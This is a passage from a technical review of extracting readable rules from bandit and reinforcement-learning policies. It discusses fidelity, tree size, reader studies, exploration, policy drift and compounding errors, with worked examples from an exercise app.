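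They also found that for some pairs of models, agreement near the budget boundary was less stable than overall agreement. One likely reason is that a small tree gives everyone in a leaf the same score. Suppose there are 100 eligible people and 70 places, and a tree has three leaves:

| Leaf | People | Estimated benefit | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.20 | 50 |
| B | 40 | 0.12 | 20 |
| C | 10 | 0.03 | 0 |

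The tree gives no basis for choosing 20 of the 40 people in leaf B. If the original model also selects everyone in leaf A and its own top 20 from leaf B, a random pick from leaf B will match 10 of those 20 on average. Of the 80 people selected by at least one policy, 60 are then selected by both, for a similarity of 0.75, even though the tree has sorted everyone into the right group.

Choosing at random within leaf B loses little value. If the original model's estimates in the leaf are spread evenly from 0.10 to 0.14, the 20 people it ranks highest have an average benefit of 0.13, compared with 0.12 for 20 people chosen at random. Averaged over all 100 people, the difference is 0.002 per person. But someone in leaf B who misses out can't find out why from the tree.

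Acharva and Yener's copies came within 0.011 of the original models on their measure of utility. This is weaker evidence of successful copying than it appears, because much cruder policies were also competitive, including one that didn't use the estimated benefits to group people. None of the planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When many different policies have about the same utility, a small gap in utility can't show that one is a good copy of another. The utilities are also estimated from observational data, so they depend on assumptions about why people had these conditions in the first place.

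### The same choices for different reasons

Rules can match a policy almost perfectly while relying on a feature that the policy ignores. Suppose the app's policy suggests stretching when it rains and walking otherwise. The context also includes whether humidity is high, which the policy does not use. If humidity is high almost exactly when it rains, a tree learner could pick humidity instead and produce "if humid, stretch; else walk", which would give nearly the same suggestions.

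| Context | Share of rounds, home city | Share of rounds, coastal city | Policy | Humidity rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raining, humid | 29% | 29% | stretch | stretch |
| Raining, not humid | 1% | 1% | stretch | walk |
| Dry, humid | 1% | 40% | walk | stretch |
| Dry, not humid | 69% | 30% | walk | walk |

The rule's fidelity is 98% in the home city but 59% in a coastal city with many humid, rainless days, although neither the policy nor the rule has changed. If rain and humidity always occurred together in the home city, fidelity there would be 100%, and no test on that city's contexts could distinguish the rule from the policy.

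One way to look for such differences is *permutation importance*, which means shuffling one feature among the records, leaving the others unchanged, and measuring the effect, for instance by counting how often the choice changes. Shuffling rain changes the policy's choice in about 42% of the home city's records but never changes the humidity rule's choice. Shuffling humidity changes the rule's choice but never the policy's. The policy and the rule therefore depend on different features, even though they agree 98% of the time.

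Dmitruka and Freivalds found a difference of this kind on the power grid. The network's most important feature was the load on line 11, and line loads were its most important type of feature overall. For both the tree and the forest, the most important feature was the busbar to which one particular element was connected, and such connections were the most important type overall. An operator who used the tree to explain the network's decisions would wrongly conclude that line loads have little influence on them.

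Dmitruka and Freivalds do not think the difference is necessarily a flaw. Operators already think about switching in terms of connections, so they may find the tree easier to check. But the tree may generalize poorly if the same connections occur with different electrical loads. Dmitruka and Freivalds also caution that permutation importance is hard to interpret when features are correlated, partly because shuffling creates combinations that rarely or never occur.

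With a bandit, a program can test the reasons more directly by querying the snapshot in artificial contexts. In the app, the contexts "dry and humid" and "raining and not humid" are enough to show that the policy follows rain. This works less well if the two features never differed during training. LinUCB, for example, fits its reward estimates by ridge regression, which gives two identical features equal weights. A tree copied from it would mention only rain or only humidity, and either reason alone would be an incomplete account of what the policy computes.

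### Tree size and pruning

Studies often measure readability by counting leaves, clauses or literals, because a program can do this without human participants. Ringer and Tokic count leaves, a measure that does not depend on how a program writes out the rules. They acknowledge that people might find a larger tree with clear features more readable than a smaller one with obscure features, and call for user studies to check which measures correspond to human understanding.

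The reward that a tree of a given size can earn depends heavily on the task. Their trees had at most 1,024 leaves before pruning and gave these average rewards in reinforcement learning:

| Task | Neural network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| CartPole | 500 | 488 |
| LunarLander (four actions) | 149 | 233 |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2D | 3,917 | 1,815 |

Ringer and Tokic think the limit on leaves probably caused the large losses on the last two tasks, which involve controlling the joints of a simulated body. On those tasks, even a tree too large for anyone to read lost around half the reward. On CartPole, however, they pruned a tree from eight leaves to six without reducing its reward.

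Besides deleting the least-visited nodes, they tried two simpler pruning methods. One cuts the tree at a maximum depth and replaces everything below with the most common action. The other removes splits below nodes where one action dominates, as measured by the Gini impurity, $1-\sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the share of samples with action $k$.

Like pruning by visits, impurity pruning can delete rare decisions. A node where the app stays silent 95% of the time and sends a prompt 5% of the time has an impurity of only 0.095, compared with 0.5 for an even split. A threshold of 0.1 would turn this node into a leaf that never sends a prompt, the same as the constant rule.

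The method based on visits limits how much reward the edits can lose, but it doesn't protect fidelity. Suppose the original tree earns 200, the tolerance is 5% and the floor is 80%. Each edit may lower the reward by up to 10 from its previous level, as long as the reward stays at or above 160. Many small losses can add up to a fifth of the original reward, and an edit that changes the tree's choices without lowering the reward will always pass. The tree's owner would therefore have to measure fidelity again before using the edited tree as an explanation.

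A tree's leaf count is a better measure of how hard the whole tree is to check than of how hard it is to follow one case through it. The power-grid tree has 100 leaves and a longest path of 18 questions, so it is laborious to audit. But if its largest leaf really is near the top, most cases need at most three questions, which makes the tree easy to apply.

### Tests with readers

Two studies tested whether people could follow extracted trees. In 2025, Qian and colleagues showed 30 people trained in reinforcement learning a decision tree extracted from a network and asked them which action the tree would choose in states from Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers recorded the participants' accuracy, their response times and, after four trials, their trust in the tree on a scale from 1 to 5. For *ReShap*, they used the same design with 50 participants.

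One of the four questions in *ReShap* gives feature 2 as 6,187.522, feature 4 as 765.015 and feature 12 as 6,892.513. With the tree from the 2025 study, a participant would answer it like this:

1. Is feature 12 at most 14,173.283? Yes, so go left.
2. Is feature 4 at most 2,304.729? Yes, so go left.
3. Is feature 2 at most 6,694.608? Yes, so the answer is action 7.

*ReShap* has a different tree, which starts with feature 13 and uses thresholds such as 0.81 and 20.08. The paper states that the questions were based on this new tree, but the features and the size of the numbers in the questions fit the old one. The 50 participants therefore probably followed a different tree from the one whose fidelity and reward *ReShap* reports.

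The *ReShap* study reports answers, response times and trust ratings only in charts, without averages. The 2025 paper concludes that its method substantially improves human understanding, but the task can't establish an improvement because all participants worked with the same tree. A comparison would need other participants to predict the actions from a formula, from recordings of the game or without any help.

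The trees that *ReShap* prints stop at a depth of three to stay legible, but its fidelity and reward figures are for the full trees. A reader may find the short tree easy to follow and assume that the published fidelity applies to it. Fidelity and readability should be measured on the same rules, even if that makes one of the numbers worse.

These studies measure accuracy as agreement with the tree, which does not always match the policy. If participants follow a tree correctly in 90% of cases and the tree matches the policy in 80% of the same cases, their predictions of the policy are only guaranteed to be right in 70%. A study of how well people understand the policy itself should ask participants to predict what it will do and score their answers against its actual choices.

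The trust ratings are even harder to interpret, because high trust is dangerous if the rules don't deserve it. One overall rating after four trials can't show whether people trust correct decisions more than incorrect ones. That would require separate ratings for each kind.

### Applying a rule and understanding it

Readers can follow the tree for Ms. Pac-Man just by comparing numbers. Its features are outputs of a neural network that compresses the game's images into 16 values, and nobody has established what feature 12 represents. Participants could answer every question correctly without learning whether the network is chasing a pellet or avoiding a ghost. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this loss of meaning as a limitation. The published Iris clauses failed in a different way, because a reader can evaluate all of them correctly and still not know which arm the bandit plays.

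Putting the rule into sentences does not solve the problem. *ReShap* includes a language model's explanation that the agent took action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and features 7 and 11 were below theirs. This only restates the path through the tree. Asking people which format they like does not solve the problem either. Meta's interviews, for example, recorded preferences and expectations but did not test understanding.

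Named features help much more. In the moon-landing task, one path in a *ReShap* tree has three conditions: vertical velocity at most −0.05, angular velocity at most 0.02, and vertical velocity at most −0.1. The third condition implies the first, so the path reduces to a two-condition clause: "if the vertical velocity is at most −0.1 and the angular velocity is at most 0.02, fire the main engine". Most people can see why a falling spacecraft should fire its main engine.

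But the reason comes from the reader's knowledge of physics. The tree contains only the thresholds, and a reader can think of an equally convincing reason for a rule that holds by accident. In the humid city, "people prefer to stay indoors when the air is heavy" would sound like a sensible explanation of a policy that doesn't use humidity.

Even when the rules use the right features, they don't show how much evidence supports them. The app might learn "if raining, no message" because hundreds of walk prompts failed in the rain, or because three failed and it rarely tried again. The rule and its fidelity would be the same in both cases. In the first case, the owner can probably leave the policy alone, but in the second, the app needs to send more prompts in the rain before anyone relies on the rule. Printing each arm's estimated reward and number of records beside the rule would let a reader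 tell these cases apart.

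## What fixed rules miss when a bandit explores and keeps learning

Fidelity compares the rules with the bandit's greedy choices in one snapshot. A log contains the arms the bandit played, some of them at random, while its estimates and record counts kept changing. Even rules with perfect fidelity will therefore disagree with the log, and the owner can calculate how much of the disagreement comes from random exploration.

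### The ceiling on agreement

Let $p(a\mid x)$ be the probability that the policy plays arm $a$ in context $x$. A deterministic rule names one arm, $m(x)$, so it matches the policy's draw with probability $p(m(x)\mid x)$. The best it can do in that context is to name the most probable arm. Averaging over contexts gives

$$P[\text{match}]=\mathbb{E}_x\big[p(m(x)\mid x)\big]\le\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_a p(a\mid x)\Big].$$

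Under epsilon-greedy with $K$ arms, the bandit picks the greedy arm with probability $1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon/K$ in every context. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and five arms, this probability is 0.92, so no deterministic rule, however long, can be expected to match the bandit's action in more than 92% of new rounds.

An owner who knows $\varepsilon$ can easily correct the score. Rules that match the greedy choice in a share $F$ of contexts will match the log in a share $0.92F+0.02(1-F)=0.02+0.9F$ of rounds, so 83% agreement with the log means 90% fidelity.

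Under Thompson sampling, the ceiling depends on how much the bandit has learned. Suppose the most probable arm has a probability of 0.99 in contexts that make up 80% of rounds, and 0.55 in the rest. The ceiling is $0.8\times0.99+0.2\times0.55=0.902$. If more data later raise the 0.55 to 0.95, the ceiling becomes 0.982. The rules' agreement with the log can therefore rise by eight percentage points without any change in the rules or the most probable arms.

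Probabilistic rules, like the logic programs that Baugh and colleagues extracted, can give the probability of each choice, such as 92% for the greedy arm and 2% for each of the other four. They still can't predict a single draw. If a test draws an arm from such a rule and compares it with the policy's own draw, the two will match in only $0.92^2+4\times0.02^2=84.8\%$ of rounds. That is worse than the deterministic rule's 92%, even though the probabilistic rule's probabilities are exactly right.

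It is better to compare the probabilities directly. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, use half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$W(\pi,\pi'\mid x)=\tfrac12\sum_a\big|\pi(a\mid x)-\pi'(a\mid x)\big|.$$

This is 0 for the perfect probabilistic rule and 0.08 for the rule that always names the greedy choice.

### The same context, a different arm

UCB makes no random draws, so a rule can match one snapshot of it perfectly. Over many rounds, however, it can play different arms in the same context. Take two arms, A and B, at two points in time:

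| Time | A: estimate + bonus | B: estimate + bonus | Arm played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 0.50 + 0.02 = 0.52 | 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55 | B |
| Later | 0.50 + 0.02 = 0.52 | 0.45 + 0.03 = 0.48 | A |

B's bonus has fallen because the bandit has collected more records about B, while the context and the estimates have stayed the same. The bandit switches away from B once the bonus drops below 0.07. The bonus can fall further, to 0.03, because a method such as LinUCB also learns about B from records in similar contexts.

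A rule that uses only context features picks the same arm before and after the switch, so it must be wrong in one of the two periods. If the log contains 300 rounds in this context before the switch and 700 after, the best such rule matches 70% of them. A rule that also uses the bonuses can be exact, such as "if B's bonus exceeds A's by more than 0.05, play B; else play A". But to apply it, the reader needs the current bonuses, which depend on the earlier contexts and arms, and the 0.05 threshold is valid only until the estimates change.

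Some bandits are designed to work this way. *Practical and Optimal Algorithm for Linear Contextual Bandits with Rare Parameter Updates* (Yu and Oh, 2026) describes algorithms that use new rewards to update their estimates only a handful of times. Between updates, the algorithms still track the contexts they have seen and the arms they have played, and use this record to determine where they are uncertain. The policy therefore changes between updates, and rules extracted after one update may stop matching it before the next.

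### Models that last for one round

TreeBootstrap and the Thompson sampling version of the Tsetlin bandit resample their records every round, so their trees or clauses can change even if no new record has arrived.

Suppose the app has 100 records for walk prompts, and a one-question tree picks whichever feature predicts the most rewards correctly. Rain and high humidity give the same prediction in 96 records. In the other four, rain is right three times and humidity once. The tree fitted to the actual records splits on rain, but humidity predicts better in about 9% of resamples and ties with rain in another 13%. A user who asked for the tree behind each day's message would occasionally get one that splits on humidity, only because of which records were randomly drawn.

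Printing one of these trees as "the policy" is misleading. A program can instead refit the models many times to the same records and count how often each arm is chosen. With 1,000 refits, an estimated probability near 0.90 has a margin of error of about two percentage points. This takes 1,000 times as much computation as making the decision, so it is better suited to auditing selected cases than to routine logging.

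To explain a single decision later, the owner needs a record such as this one, from the epsilon-greedy app with three arms:

```
snapshot        round 41,200
context         NOT raining, NOT active yesterday
greedy choice   walk prompt
arm played      stretch prompt
probability     0.033
exploratory     yes
```

For a resampling method, the snapshot should include the random seed so that a program can rebuild the exact model. The probability shows how unusual the choice was, and off-policy evaluation also requires it. Without the last line, a reader might invent a reason why stretching suits dry days after rest, when the app had chosen stretching at random.

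A round can count as exploratory either because the algorithm picks an arm at random or because it plays an arm other than the greedy choice. Under epsilon-greedy with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and five arms, the first definition covers 10% of rounds and the second covers 8%, because a fifth of the random draws land on the greedy choice. The second definition also works for UCB and Thompson sampling.

Keeping such records takes planning. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024) warns that, without planning, keeping an online algorithm faithful to its design during a trial can become difficult and expensive. The paper describes an autonomous monitoring system for this purpose.

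### Displays of a bandit's state

*TS-Insight* (Vares, Durant and colleagues, 2025) presents a dashboard that shows developers the numbers behind Thompson sampling. For each arm, it plots the plausible range of success rates, the counts of successes and failures, and coloured lines marking the rounds in which the algorithm played that arm. Another view compares each arm's estimate with its random draw in a single round.

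One example comes from a system that searches for relevant papers for literature reviews. In round 228, arm 8 had the highest estimated success rate, but the system played arm 7 because arm 7's draw was close to 1. The choice succeeded, and the system played arm 7 more often afterwards. The draw explains the decision exactly, without relying on a model that imitates the policy and could be wrong.

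The dashboard also covers a version of Thompson sampling that gradually discounts old data by multiplying all the counts by a number slightly below 1 in every round. Suppose an arm has 45 successes and 55 failures, the multiplier is 0.99, and the algorithm doesn't play the arm for 230 rounds. The counts shrink to about 4.5 and 5.5. The estimate is still 45%, but the standard deviation of the draw has tripled, from 5 to 15 percentage points. The arm's chance of being played can therefore change a lot while its estimate stays fixed, as in the UCB example.

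Vares and colleagues state that their plots don't extend to contextual bandits or to UCB, and they leave a user study to future work. A contextual version would be harder to build because each context has its own estimates and draws.

In *Designing an Interpretable Interface for Contextual Bandits*, Maher, Gobbo and colleagues (2024) present a display for the marketing staff who run these bandits. Its main measure is *value gain*, the estimated reward of the full bandit minus that of a version without some component, such as an arm or a context feature. They calculate it from logged data with off-policy evaluation. In their example, a bandit chooses which in-app offer a mobile game shows. The $0.99 offer has a value gain of $0.17, so the bandit earns an estimated 17 cents more per player with that offer available.

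Value gain measures how much a component adds to reward, not when the bandit uses it. If two arms earn nearly the same reward, a feature that decides between them can change thousands of choices and still have a value gain close to zero.

Three marketing professionals tested the interface in 45-minute interviews. All three understood the main figure, the percentage improvement over the original offer, and could identify the weaker offers. The "expected benefit" column showed the value gain of each arm, but none of them could say what each offer was being compared with, even after extensive prompting. Two used the chart of feature contributions to reason about which features to remove, while the third relied on experience of how users behave in different countries.

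Maher and colleagues conclude that a careful design can let non-experts manage complex systems, but three interviews are thin support for that. Worryingly, all three participants said they would keep the bandit running based only on the headline figure, which came without any measure of statistical uncertainty, though each asked for information about significance.

### Rules about the history

A rule can describe exploration if its conditions refer to what has happened so far. Mutti, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *A Classification View on Meta Learning Bandits*, write a whole exploration plan as a decision tree. They assume that the bandit faces one of a finite collection of problems, which it can study beforehand in a simulator or in old data. For the exercise app, the problems might be three kinds of user:

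```
Send 30 walk prompts. More than 45% successful?
├─ yes: use the policy for walkers
└─ no:  Send 30 stretch prompts. More than 45% successful?
        ├─ yes: use the policy for stretchers
        └─ no:  use the policy for people who dislike prompts
```

The tree branches on observed rewards, so its decision in the same context can change as evidence comes in. A doctor or a user could read the plan before it starts, which is impossible with Thompson sampling because its choices depend on random draws.

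The main assumption is that any two problems in the collection are separated, meaning that at least one arm's average reward differs between them by more than $\lambda$. If walk prompts work 60% of the time for walkers and 30% of the time for everyone else, a test of 30 prompts would put a walker on the wrong branch about 5% of the time. If the gap were 3 percentage points instead of 30, an equally reliable test would take roughly 3,000 prompts.

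With $M$ problems and $H$ rounds, Mutti and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at most of the order

$$\frac{C^*}{\lambda^2}\log^2\!\big(C^*MH\big),$$

where $C^*$ is the depth of the best possible tree for telling the problems apart. Without separation, the worst-case regret of any method grows at least as $\sqrt{MH}$. Going from a thousand rounds to a million multiplies $\sqrt{H}$ by about 32, but the squared logarithm by less than 4.

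The theorem covers bandits with contexts, but the experiments tested only bandits without them, and the learner knew the collection of problems exactly. With 40 problems and 40 arms, the tree identified the right problem in fewer than 1,000 plays on average. Its regret was roughly similar to that of a form of Thompson sampling that also knew the collection. On the collections designed to be hard, the tree settled on an answer sooner but lost more reward while exploring.

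There are two reasons for caution before using such a plan in the app. First, a user who fits none of the three types still ends up at one of the leaves, and the plan then stops exploring, so the mistake would go undetected. Second, when contexts matter, each leaf holds a policy that compares weighted sums of the context features, so that policy may itself need to be turned into rules, even though the route to the leaf is readable.

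*Contextualized Policy Recovery* (Deuschel, Ellington and colleagues, 2024) takes the opposite approach and uses a neural network to process the history. It models how doctors make decisions, so its evidence comes from imitating people rather than from a bandit. At each step, a recurrent network takes a patient's earlier measurements and treatments and produces the weights of a new logistic regression for that patient, which predicts the doctor's next decision from the latest measurements.

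The method reached an AUROC of 0.82 on antibiotic prescriptions for 4,195 intensive-care patients. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Ordinary logistic regression reached 0.57 and the best black-box network 0.84. An earlier tree-based method reached 0.68, but the comparison is not exact because Deuschel and colleagues took that figure from the original publication and used one fewer feature in their own work.

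The weight the model gives a measurement depends on the patient's history. For example, once a patient is on antibiotics, a high creatinine level, which can indicate kidney damage, makes the model less likely to predict that treatment will continue. A single set of weights for all patients would hide this effect by averaging across different histories.

But with up to six time steps per patient, the method can produce about 25,000 small models, and the network that generates them is still a black box. A reader can see how creatinine affected one prediction, but not why the network gave it that weight. Deuschel and colleagues also offer a version that adds up the effects of all past observations. This lowers AUROC by two or three points, and networks still set the weights.

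On the other task, predicting orders for brain scans, the method scored 0.72, while a separate logistic regression for each combination of the few context features scored 0.71. When the relevant history is that simple, an owner can list the cases instead of using the network.

### Policies that stay fixed between updates

Another option is to make the bandit easier to describe by updating it only at scheduled times, so that rules extracted after each update stay valid until the next. Ruan, Yang and Zhou (2020), in *Linear Bandits with Limited Adaptivity and Learning Distributional Optimal Design*, showed that when contexts come from a fixed distribution, the number of batches a linear bandit needs for the best possible regret grows only as $\log\log T$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. With logarithms to base 2, that is about 4 for a million rounds and 5 for a billion, before a constant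 factor. If an adversary chooses the contexts, the bandit needs more policy changes, and their number grows as $\log T$ and also increases with the number of features.

In these strict batches, the bandit's rule for choosing arms can't depend on earlier contexts from the same batch. Yu and Oh dropped that restriction to save computation. Their algorithm's running time grows with the square of the number of features, while that of Ruan and colleagues' method grows with the fourth power. An owner who wants a policy that stays fixed within each batch may therefore need more computing time.

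*Distilled Thompson Sampling* (Namkoong, Daulton and Bakshy, 2020) distills Thompson sampling into a policy that stays fixed between updates. After each batch, usually of 1,000 contexts, a program computes what Thompson sampling would play in many contexts and trains a small network to reproduce the probabilities. That network makes the live decisions until the next update, so anyone can query its exact probabilities. On four tasks, its regret was comparable to that of ordinary Thompson sampling. It took less than 0.2 milliseconds per decision, compared with 4.8 milliseconds for the slowest undistilled method.

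The copy could in principle be a tree with probabilities in its leaves. Their regret bound holds for any sequence of policies and adds a penalty of

$$L\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{2\,\mathbb{E}[D_t]},$$

where $D_t$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Thompson sampling's arm probabilities and the copy's in round $t$, and $L$ limits the size of the confidence bounds used in the proof. Cutting the divergence to a quarter halves the penalty. If the copy gives zero probability to an arm that Thompson sampling might play, the divergence is infinite and the bound is useless. This rules out deterministic rules, which would also stop the exploration that the bandit needs.

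Namkoong and colleagues tested only neural networks as copies, so the regret that a readable tree would add is unknown. The bound also averages over problems drawn from the bandit's prior. They conjecture that small copying errors could build up on the worst single problem, because the copy also collects the data for the next update.

### How fast a policy changes

A bandit that updates more often needs a check on whether the rules extracted from it are still current. Schaul and colleagues' $W$, averaged over contexts, measures how much the policy has changed between two snapshots. For greedy choices, this average is the share of contexts in which the chosen arm has changed.

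"The Phenomenon of Policy Churn" reports that when a standard neural network learned to play Atari games, a single update changed the greedy action in roughly 10% of states. More than 50 practitioners had estimated how many updates a change of that size would take, and their median answer was 1,000. On Pong, each update still changed about 5% of greedy actions after the score had stopped improving. A flat reward curve is therefore poor evidence that rules extracted earlier still describe the policy.

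Bandits don't estimate long-term value, so these figures may not apply to them. But the policy still changed rapidly when Schaul and colleagues trained the network by plain regression on a fixed dataset, which is close to how a neural bandit learns its reward estimates. The policy changed far less when they replaced the deep network with a linear model, so rules for LinUCB should stay current longer than rules for a neural bandit.

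Suppose the rules match the old snapshot's greedy choice in 95% of contexts, and the greedy choice has since changed in 3%. The rules still match the new snapshot in at least 92% of contexts, since new mismatches can occur only where the greedy choice changed. To measure this change, the owner should compare the current snapshot directly with the one that produced the rules. Adding up the changes from successive updates would exaggerate the drift, because the greedy choice often switches back to an earlier arm.

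Changes in the rules don't reliably show how much the policy's choices have changed. Two trees can split on rain and yesterday's activity in the opposite order and still choose the same arm in every context, so a reader who compares the printouts will think the policies differ when they don't. Moving a threshold from 400 to 450 steps looks minor but may affect many people.

*Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing* (Côté and Côté, 2026) measures how much a model's predictions and its structure change when insurers retrain it. The models add up one curve per feature, plus some curves for pairs of features, and the paper compares each curve before and after retraining. Some customers' predictions barely moved even though the curves behind them had changed a lot, because the changes cancelled out.

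They could reduce both by starting the new model from the old one's predictions. This cut the average change in predictions by 30% to 88% for two kinds of model, usually with less than a 1% loss in predictive performance. For the readable kind, it also halved the change in the curves in eight of nine tests. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) uses a distance between trees to find retrained trees that stay close to earlier ones, partly so that physicians keep trusting them.

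Anchoring is safe for a model that makes the decisions, but a tree that only describes a bandit can become wrong if it stays close to the previous tree while the bandit's policy changes. The owner should first set a minimum fidelity to the new snapshot, then choose the tree most similar to the previous one among those that meet it.

Rules can also describe only where two versions of a model differ. In *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules*, Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023) label each case by whether two versions of a classifier disagree, fit a tree to those labels, and report only the branches that predict disagreement. For two snapshots of a bandit, the labels would be "same arm" and "different arm".

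In tests on electricity data, the method worked well after an abrupt shift. With an average of 7.5 rules, it found 82% of the disagreements between the two versions, and 86% of the cases it flagged were real disagreements. After a small change, it found only 25% of the disagreements with two rules, and about half of the cases it flagged were wrong. Its accuracy was still 95%, because the two versions agreed almost everywhere. Such a tool can list no changes even when something has changed.

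### When to extract the rules again

Meta repeats its extraction after every retraining, which makes sense when updates are rare and nobody has to approve the new rules. Otherwise, the owner has to weigh the work of each extraction against the harm of using stale rules. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) formulates the same problem for retraining, where the goal is a schedule that minimizes the total cost of the retrains and of the errors made by whichever model is most recent.

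Suppose reviewing a new set of rules costs 400 units, and the daily cost of using stale rules rises by 2 units each day. Over $n$ days, staleness costs about $n^2$ units, so the average daily cost, including one review, is $400/n+n$. This is lowest at $n=20$. If the policy drifted four times as fast, so that the staleness cost also rose four times as fast, the best interval would be 10 days. A fixed schedule doesn't suit a bandit that changes in bursts, so it also helps to compare the old rules with each new policy snapshot and extract new rules early if fidelity falls below a set limit.

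Updating only the rules that have failed would avoid replacing the whole tree. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson, October 2026) does this for a simulated warehouse robot. When the robot may be stuck, a tree determines whether it should replan, wait, call a human or carry on. If the tree has no trusted rule for the situation, a language model chooses the action, and that choice becomes a rule.

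New rules start short. If the language model's output later contradicts a rule, the program splits that rule at the first feature on which the two situations differ. For example, the app's rule might be "if raining, stretch", but the model might output "no message" for a rainy day at work. The program would then add a check for being at work and leave the rest of the tree unchanged. A rule becomes trusted once the model's output has confirmed it in two separate episodes.

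Calls to the language model fell from 1.8 to 0.1 per episode over 200 practice layouts. Without the language model, the finished trees handled an average of 18.3 of 20 new layouts correctly, compared with 18 for hand-written rules and 16.3 for the language model alone.

The program also replays past episodes with each intervention removed, and retires rules whose interventions mostly turn out to be unnecessary or harmful. One such rule, which made the robot wait for every pedestrian in its way, had looked successful because pedestrians usually move on anyway. But when the robot drove the same layout repeatedly, the language model sometimes gave it the retired rule again.

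If the teacher were a bandit, the program would have to compare the tree with the bandit's greedy choice, not the arm it played. Ceder and colleagues stop trusting a path in the tree after three contradictions. Under epsilon-greedy with five arms and $\varepsilon=0.1$, exploration contradicts even a perfect rule in 8% of rounds, so three contradictions would take only about 38 rounds on average.

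A bandit also keeps learning after the tree is trained to copy it. In the robot system, the program applies a trusted rule without consulting the teacher, so it could miss a change in the teacher's view. Querying a bandit's snapshot takes almost no compute, so the program can check trusted rules in every round. The replays are harder to transfer to an app because they need a simulator.

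## When actions change later contexts

In a true bandit problem, choosing the wrong arm loses reward only in that round. In many systems that run as bandits, an action also changes later contexts. A recommended video can change what a user wants to watch next week, and a badly timed prompt can make someone ignore an exercise app for days. One wrong rule can therefore lead to contexts that nobody used to fit or test the rules.

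### How errors compound

Suppose the exercise app's trained policy always sends the right prompt, walk or stretch, for a reward of 1. A wrong prompt gives a reward of 0 and annoys the user, who then ignores every prompt until the app stays silent for one round. The context includes whether the user is annoyed, and the policy learned early in training to stay silent when they are. It no longer sends wrong prompts, so its recent log contains no annoyed users. Rules fitted to that log match the policy in 99% of contexts but don't cover annoyance, so after its first wrong prompt, an app following them would keep prompting the annoyed user forever.

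The user is still content after $t$ rounds with probability $0.99^t$, so the expected loss over $T$ rounds is the sum of $1-0.99^t$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ as the disagreement rate, this gives:

| Rounds | Loss if prompts had no lasting effect | Loss with annoyance | $T^2\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 1.97 | 4 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 37.2 | 100 |

Increasing the number of rounds from 10 to 20 doubles the loss when prompts have no lasting effect and nearly quadruples it when they do. Fidelity measured on the policy's log would be 99% in both cases.

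The last column gives a general limit from imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert. The limit comes from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010). If the copy disagrees with the expert in a share $\varepsilon$ of the states that the expert visits, and the loss at each step lies between 0 and 1, the copy's extra loss over $T$ steps is at most $T^2\varepsilon$. This is because the copy has $T$ chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can affect up to $T$ later steps. In some problems, the loss does grow this fast. In a true bandit, the value gap is at most $\Delta\varepsilon$ per round, so the total is at most $T\Delta\varepsilon$.

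Garrido-Merchán's bound, which limits the loss in a single round to $2R_{\max}\varepsilon$, grows in a similar way when actions have later effects. With a discount factor $\gamma$, which makes later rewards count for less, the bound becomes $2R_{\max}\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ plays the role of $T$. On his key-and-door task with $\gamma=0.99$, copies that disagreed with the network about 5% of the time had a typical bound of 994, but the actual difference in reward was 0.073.

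The exact difference depends on where the disagreements fall. If $J$ is the expected discounted reward, then

$$J(\pi)-J(m)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s:\,m(s)\ne\pi(s)} d(s)\,A_m\big(s,\pi(s)\big),$$

where $d(s)$ is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state $s$, and $A_m(s,\pi(s))$ is the change in the copy's long-run reward if it took the policy's action once in that state. Adding up the absolute values gives a bound that was tighter by a median factor of about 13,700. Calculating it requires a complete model of the environment, which nobody has for the users of an app.

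More recent theory gives a better guarantee for plain copying. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) train the copy to assign high probability to the expert's actions rather than to minimize its number of mistakes. For a deterministic expert that follows the same policy at every step, the loss from a given number of demonstrations grows only in proportion to $T$. However, this result assumes the expert is among the candidate policies. A small tree usually can't reproduce a neural network exactly, so the guarantee seldom covers extracted rules.

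### DAgger: labelling the states that the copy reaches

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is the remedy that Ross and colleagues propose. It works like this:

1. Run the original policy, called the teacher, and fit a copy to its actions.
2. Run the copy and record the states it reaches.
3. Query the teacher for its action in each of those states.
4. Add the new labels to all the earlier data and refit the copy.
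5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the copy that performs best in validation.

In the app, the user is annoyed in about 37 of the first 100 rounds under the original rules. The teacher labels all those contexts "no message", and refitting adds the clause "if annoyed, no message" to the rules. Each wrong prompt now loses two rounds, one for the prompt and one for the silence that follows. The expected loss over 100 rounds falls from 37.2 to 2.0, although fidelity on the teacher's log is still 99%.

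Ross and colleagues prove that if the copy disagrees with the teacher in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states that the copy itself visits, its extra loss is at most $uT\varepsilon$. Here $u$ is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. In the app $u$ is 2, so the bound is $2\times100\times0.01=2$. If a wrong prompt made the user delete the app, $u$ could be as large as $T$, and the bound would again grow quadratically with $T$.

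DAgger was tested on two video games. In a kart race, fitting a controller to more of a human driver's laps did not reduce its falls off the track, because the laps were all alike and seldom showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 iterations of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., a controller fitted only to the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and the data contained no examples of getting unstuck.

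The gain was much smaller in handwriting recognition, where accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. In that task, the only input that depends on earlier predictions is the previous letter, and one misread letter has little lasting effect on accuracy.

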